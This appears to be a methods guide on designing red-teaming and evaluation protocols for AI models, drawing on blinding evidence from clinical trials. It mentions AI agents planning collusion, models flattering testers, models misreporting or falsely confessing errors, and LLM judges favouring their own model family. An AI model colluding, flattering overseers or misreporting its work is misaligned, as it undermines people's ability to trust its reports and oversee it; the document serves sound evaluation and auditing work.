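The team writes down what reviewers will score before the first session, because a tester who has already formed an opinion of the model can choose criteria that fit that opinion. The criteria should be narrow, such as whether the model admits that the log contradicts its report before the tester offers an excuse. A broad question like "Is the model honest?" invites an overall impression. Criteria written in advance will miss behaviour that nobody expected, so the scoring form also needs a space to record it.

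The team then records everything, including the exact wording of the prompts, the model's settings, any conversations the tester abandoned, and a log of what the model did. Reviewers need the log because a model's words and actions can differ. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents that had to cooperate on tasks such as arranging hospital transfers. An LLM judge read the agents' messages for signs of collusion, while a separate measure compared the results of their actions with what full cooperation would have achieved. Agents often planned to collude but didn't follow through, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", so a reviewer who saw only the messages would have reported a harm that never happened.

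After each session, the tester writes down a verdict and the reasons for it, and a coordinator seals both. The tester's opinion then can't influence the reviewers, and the tester can't revise the verdict after hearing theirs.

The coordinator removes the model's name and the tester's private notes from the record. Anything the tester typed to the model has to stay, because it influenced the replies. If the coordinator cut a compliment about the model's honesty, the model's next claim to be honest would look spontaneous. Readers of Blake Lemoine's LaMDA interview had a similar problem, because he had edited the prompts.

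At least two reviewers score the transcripts separately, and the coordinator compares their scores before opening the tester's verdict. Reviewers who disagree reread the passage and the criterion. If they still disagree, a third person decides. The final report should keep the original scores, because a senior reviewer can win an argument even when wrong. A tester who disagrees with both reviewers should be able to explain why, because the tester may know something they don't.

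| What reviewers don't know | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's verdict | The pull of a colleague's opinion | Hints in the tester's questions |
| The model's name and maker | Loyalty, rivalry and reputation | A recognisable writing style |
| The tester's name | Deference to a respected colleague | Typing habits that colleagues may know |
| Each other's scores | Pressure to conform | Assumptions that all the reviewers share |

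These measures don't remove the flattery, because the compliments are part of the transcript that reviewers have to read. Blinding in a drug trial, by contrast, hides the information that might bias the assessor, which is who got the drug.

Blinding also fails by accident. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 recent trials from leading psychiatry journals. In 44 of them, the people who assessed patients officially didn't know who had received which treatment, but only 27 of the 44 explained how this was kept from them. Sixteen trials tried to stop patients from revealing their treatment, often by reminding them at each assessment not to mention it. Patients can still reveal it by using a term they learned in therapy. Similarly, a model can be identified by a phrase it often uses or a mention of its maker.

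In 11 trials, if an assessor learned which group a participant was in, someone else did the later assessments. Two trials recorded the assessments so that a new assessor could rate them after the team had masked the revealing parts. Red teams could easily do the same, since they already have the transcript.

Some trials also asked assessors to guess each patient's treatment, to check whether the blinding had worked. According to O'Keeffe, these guesses are hard to interpret because an assessor may assume that the patients who improved had the new treatment. Similarly, a reviewer who correctly guesses which model produced a transcript may have recognised its style, or may have liked the transcript and named a model with a good reputation.

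### Blinded assessors in medicine

In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same outcome, but only one knows which patients received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

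They compared the two assessors' odds ratios, meaning the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which made the treatments look better. For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51. The unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21 trials.

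Across the trials, changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients.

The same could happen in red-teaming. Suppose a tester holds 100 sessions with each of two models, and each model shows a fault in ten of them. If the tester misses the fault in three of the friendlier model's sessions, that model's odds of showing a fault will appear about a third lower than the other's. Yet the tester and an accurate reader would still agree on 197 of the 200 sessions.

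Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier research, most of which had compared trials that used blinding with different trials that didn't. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) made a large comparison of the same kind. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that unblinded assessors made treatments look better.

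| Comparison | Source | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of assessor in the same 21 trials | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Comparisons within 83 trials | Pitre and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Different trials | Pitre and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes only | Moustgaard and colleagues | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

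Comparisons within a trial are more convincing than comparisons between trials, because trials that use blinding may also differ from the rest in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could have hidden an effect in their data, but still advise researchers to use blinding. The average bias is probably real but modest, and it varies too much between trials for researchers to correct a particular result with an average.

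### From patients to transcripts

These figures don't measure the effect of rapport. The unblinded assessors knew who had received the treatment and may have hoped it would work, but they hadn't necessarily spent hours getting to know the patients. Blinded transcript reviewers lack the tester's information and also took no part in the conversation, and the medical evidence covers only the effect of withholding information.

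Hróbjartsson and colleagues also report that unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients and 18% fewer among control patients. These figures may be more useful to testers than the odds ratio, because leniency towards both groups in a clinical trial partly cancels out when the groups are compared. A red-teaming report on a single model usually has no control group, so all of the tester's leniency ends up in the result.

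Rating scales show a similar bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a review in which unblinded assessors' ratings shifted the estimated treatment effect by 0.23 standard deviations. If testers' honesty ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the same shift would be about 0.3 points.

However, red-teamers look for harm, and blinding assessors seems to matter less when harm is the outcome. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors, which indicates no difference on average. The result was almost the same for harms that required judgement. Blinding patients and the staff who cared for them mattered more. In one analysis, the odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials that left either group unblinded.

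A tester is more like the staff than the assessor, because the tester affects what happens as well as judging it. If the comparison holds, blinded review could leave most of the bias in place. But the comparison is loose, and the trials may have differed in other ways.

Blinded review can also fail if reviewers see only the transcripts that the tester flagged. They could overturn false alarms but would never see faults in the transcripts the tester didn't flag. Clinical trials can have the same problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a blinded committee only checked the verdicts of unblinded doctors, partly because such committees often see only the events that the doctors reported.

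Checking a small random sample is not much better. If a tester missed a fault in three sessions out of 100 and reviewers read ten at random, they have a 27% chance of reading at least one of the three.

### What reviewers miss

Reviewers should be less biased than the tester because the model isn't complimenting them. But they still see the model repeatedly agree with the tester's theory, which can look like mounting evidence for it. The team could remove the compliments from some reviewers' transcripts and compare their scores with those of reviewers who see the full transcripts, as a small version of the matched-reader experiment.

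Blinded reviewers also lack some of what the tester knew. The tester may have run code the model wrote in another window, or may know that a strange reply followed a network failure. A coordinator can add a factual note, such as "the tester ran this program and it crashed", but should leave out the tester's interpretation, such as "the model tried to cover up the crash".

A 25,000-word session takes about two hours to read at 200 words a minute, before any scoring. A tired reviewer may skim the later parts, where a fault that builds up slowly would appear. Even if most reviewers read short extracts in random order, at least one should read each long session from start to finish, to notice when the model contradicts something it said two hours earlier.

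If a tester doesn't ask a follow-up question, the team can reopen the saved conversation at that turn and ask it, which isn't possible when interviewing people. The model won't have seen the easier question that originally came next, so the new answer is a fair substitute for the one the tester could have had. Because replies vary, the team should ask several times. It needs the same version of the model to do this, so reviewers have to finish before access to that version ends.

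### How well readers agree

Human readers of transcripts often disagree, as the low kappas in the 2026 studies of persuading agents and virtual-world speakers showed.

Averaging several readers helps, but slowly. If one reader's rating has reliability r, the average of k readers has this reliability:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.26, as it was for trust in Müller and colleagues' film conversations, the average of two readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.41, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.58. More than half of the variation in the two-reader average would still be noise. Two readers may be enough to establish whether the model admitted that a test never ran, but not to judge how trustworthy it seemed.

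A disagreement between a tester and a reviewer isn't enough to show bias. The team should also check whether the tester's errors mostly favour the model.

Reaching agreement by discussion may reduce bias, but there is little evidence for this. Only one of the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled had unblinded assessors decide by consensus, and that trial showed no bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that this could be chance.

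### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read every transcript without fatigue or social pressure from colleagues. It may outperform human readers on some tasks, as GPT-4 did in matching users' ratings of chatbots. But it can apply a criterion differently from people, as the automated scorer of the persuasion transcripts did, so the team needs to check it on each new task.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that uses language models to invent test scenarios, play the user and score the resulting conversations from 1 to 10. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it put the transcripts in the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

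The best judge agreed with people most often on very high and very low scores, so it would help less with borderline transcripts, where a tester's rapport is most likely to change the verdict. Gupta and colleagues had also improved the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so a team that writes its own criteria may get worse results.

Judge models also scored the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's varied widely for some behaviours. Consistency is useful, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

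Removing a model's name may not blind an LLM judge, which could recognise the style of a model from its own family and favour it. Developers train LLM judges on human approval, as they do the models being tested, so judges may also favour the warm replies that this training encourages. Using a judge from a different company would reduce the family bias but not the bias towards warmth.

### Automated interviewers

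A team can also replace the human tester with a model, as Anthropic does in its automated audits. No human then grows fond of the model under test, and every model can face the same interviewer. But the choice of interviewer affects the results here too. Gupta and colleagues instructed some models to adopt peculiar habits, such as "increasing pep", and had four models interview them. The peppy model scored about six points higher than an ordinary one with most interviewers, but only about one point higher with GPT-5, so a team that used only GPT-5 could have missed the habit almost entirely.

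Automated interviews can also include leading questions. Asking an agreeable model whether a researcher's rudeness affected its decision may prompt it to report a bias it never showed. The team can check for the bias by changing only the rudeness and seeing whether the decision changes.

Rapport may even affect the interviewer. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) chat for three turns while one tried to build rapport. They then measured the other copy's trust with a questionnaire, investment games, and a test of how readily it changed its position when its partner argued against it.

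Rapport made the models easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. A friendly exchange written by the researchers also worked, as did telling the model that it already had a relationship with the other party. The models' reported trust was either barely related to their behaviour or strongly related in the opposite direction, so asking an automated interviewer whether the other model has gained its trust would be of little use.

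These models are now old, and being easy to persuade is different from scoring leniently. Still, an easy precaution is to have a model that took no part in the conversation do the scoring. That model will also read the friendly messages, but as part of a document to assess rather than its own conversation. The experiment doesn't show how much this helps.

### Rotation and time limits

If rapport grows with time, a team can limit how long each tester spends with a model. Unlike Miller, who had befriended the union leaders, a new tester has no friendship to protect and may ask the questions that the previous tester avoided. Some trials replace an assessor who becomes unblinded for a similar reason, although the problem there is leaked information rather than affection.

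Rotating testers is less effective if the new tester continues the same conversation, because the previous tester's compliments and theories remain in the model's input and affect its answers. New testers also need time to read the earlier conversation, and they may miss unusual behaviour because they don't yet know how the model usually behaves. Some testers are stricter than others, so a change in ratings after a handover may have nothing to do with rapport.

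Short sessions also remove the model's side of the history. Their main drawback is that they miss faults that only appear after hours of conversation, such as the drift in some of Mythos 5's simulated therapy sessions. They may also do less to prevent rapport than people expect. The companionship trials used conversations that lasted minutes and still found effects that grew over several weeks, so a tester who returns to the same model every day could become attached without holding a long session.

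A team can limit each tester's time with the model without shortening the session. One tester could talk to the model for two hours, then hand the conversation to another for two more. But if a fault depends on a close bond with one person, the handover may prevent it, so some long sessions should have the same tester throughout.

### A silent observer

A second person can read the conversation as it happens. The observer doesn't have to think of the next prompt, so they can focus more on checking the replies. Unlike a reviewer, they can also point out a missed question while there is still time to ask it.

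Research on lie detection gives modest support for outside review. Onlookers were less trusting than conversation partners but not reliably better at spotting lies. An observer might therefore offset a tester's leniency without judging more accurately. The observer's doubts could still be useful, because they would give the tester a reason to check.

An observer doubles the number of people in the session and can make the tester self-conscious, so the tester might show off with dramatic attacks or avoid the long, intimate conversations needed to expose some faults. The two can also end up sharing an opinion of the model if they joke about it all afternoon. To limit this, the observer could send only brief messages agreed in advance, such as "press" or "check the log", and write a separate verdict before talking with the tester. The observer shouldn't later act as a blinded reviewer.

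### Separating the two jobs

The person who has the conversation doesn't have to be the one who gives the official score. Some of the therapy trials that O'Keeffe reviewed barred therapists from the assessments and assessors from the therapy. Seven trials put the two groups in different locations. In one trial, assessors left team meetings before anyone discussed treatment.

In the psychopathy interviews by Vera and colleagues, showing empathy made evaluators judge more kindly, so a tester who has to be warm for three hours may be a poor choice to score the result. Having someone else score it would also give testers less of their own work to defend, since someone who has spent a day on an attack has a reason to call it a success.

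Even when reviewers score the transcript, the tester still decides what to ask next, and what the tester has learned may be wasted. Instead of giving a score, the tester can list the passages that seemed important and explain why in a sealed note that reviewers open after scoring.

### Training

Training should teach testers specific techniques, since a warning about flattery mostly lowers trust without reducing the flattery's influence. They can practise asking for the model's account before revealing the log, which is similar to the technique that helped Hartwig's police trainees. They can also learn to propose a bad idea on purpose, or to repeat an important question in a new conversation with the opposite slant.

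The practice sessions need known answers and should include some in which the model did nothing wrong, so that testers don't learn to suspect everything. Training testers only to agree on scores isn't enough, because they may all learn to be lenient.

Realistic training exercises take time to build and keep up to date. A tester trained on a model that gives effusive praise may not be ready for one that agrees in a serious tone.

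### A protocol for 20 hours

Suppose a team has 20 hours of conversation to find out whether a new model is truthful about its own mistakes. The team has four testers (A, B, C and D), five reviewers and a coordinator who doesn't score anything. The design below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole.

**Before the sessions.** The team agrees on three yes-or-no criteria:

- Does the model admit an error before the tester suggests an excuse?
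- Does it accept blame for an error it didn't make?
- Does its account change when the tester's tone changes?

The team also requires testers to follow up a vague answer at least twice and to try a refused request at least five times before moving on. They practise on sessions with known answers.

**The sessions.** The coordinator divides the time as follows.

| Hours | Sessions | Testers | Purpose |
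|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One long session | A throughout | Find faults that need a long relationship |
| 4 | One long session | B, then C after two hours | Keep the length but change the person |
| 8 | Eight new one-hour sessions | A, B, C and D, two each | Compare a warm opening with a neutral one |
| 4 | Saved conversations, reopened | D | Ask what the others didn't |

Each tester opens one of their two short sessions warmly and the other neutrally. The coordinator plants a false test report in four of the eight short sessions, two with each kind of opening, and doesn't tell the testers which. Four false reports are too few to measure the effect of rapport, but they can expose a tester who never checks the log. After each session, or their part of one, testers seal their verdicts before talking to anyone.

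For the review, the coordinator cuts the first 16 hours into 32 half-hour extracts, removes the model's name and adds a short factual summary to each. The coordinator also mixes in eight extracts from another model, so that reviewers can't assume every extract comes from the same one. Four reviewers read 20 extracts each in random order, which gives every extract two readers. The fifth reviewer reads both long sessions from beginning to end, looking for contradictions and gradual changes.

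An LLM judge from another company also scores the extracts. Its score doesn't count toward the result, but if it differs from both readers' scores, they look at the passage again. All the reviewers also mark places where they wanted another question.

In the last four hours, Tester D, who took no part in the long sessions, reopens the conversations at the marked places and asks each missing question several times in neutral words. Suppose the first three testers noted two extracts in which the model accepted blame for an error it hadn't made, while both readers found seven. D could return to the five the testers missed and ask, "What does the log show?" If the model corrects itself in four of them, the team has learned that the false confessions are common but easy to undo. Two reviewers score the new answers without knowing the first round's results.

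The coordinator now opens the sealed verdicts and compares them with the reviewers' scores. The team reports both, along with how often the reviewers disagreed with each other. It reports seven false confessions in 32 extracts, of which the testers had caught two. It doesn't average the two figures, because the difference may be the best sign of where the testers went wrong.

If four hours of conversation come to 25,000 words, the first four reviewers each have a little over five hours of reading. The fifth reviewer and the two who score the final answers bring the total reading time to about 29 hours. With the 20 hours of conversation, that makes nearly 50 hours, not counting the time needed to prepare extracts, record scores and discuss disagreements. A team without that much time could use fewer readers per extract, but it should keep the last four hours of conversation in reserve, since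 extra reading can't replace them.
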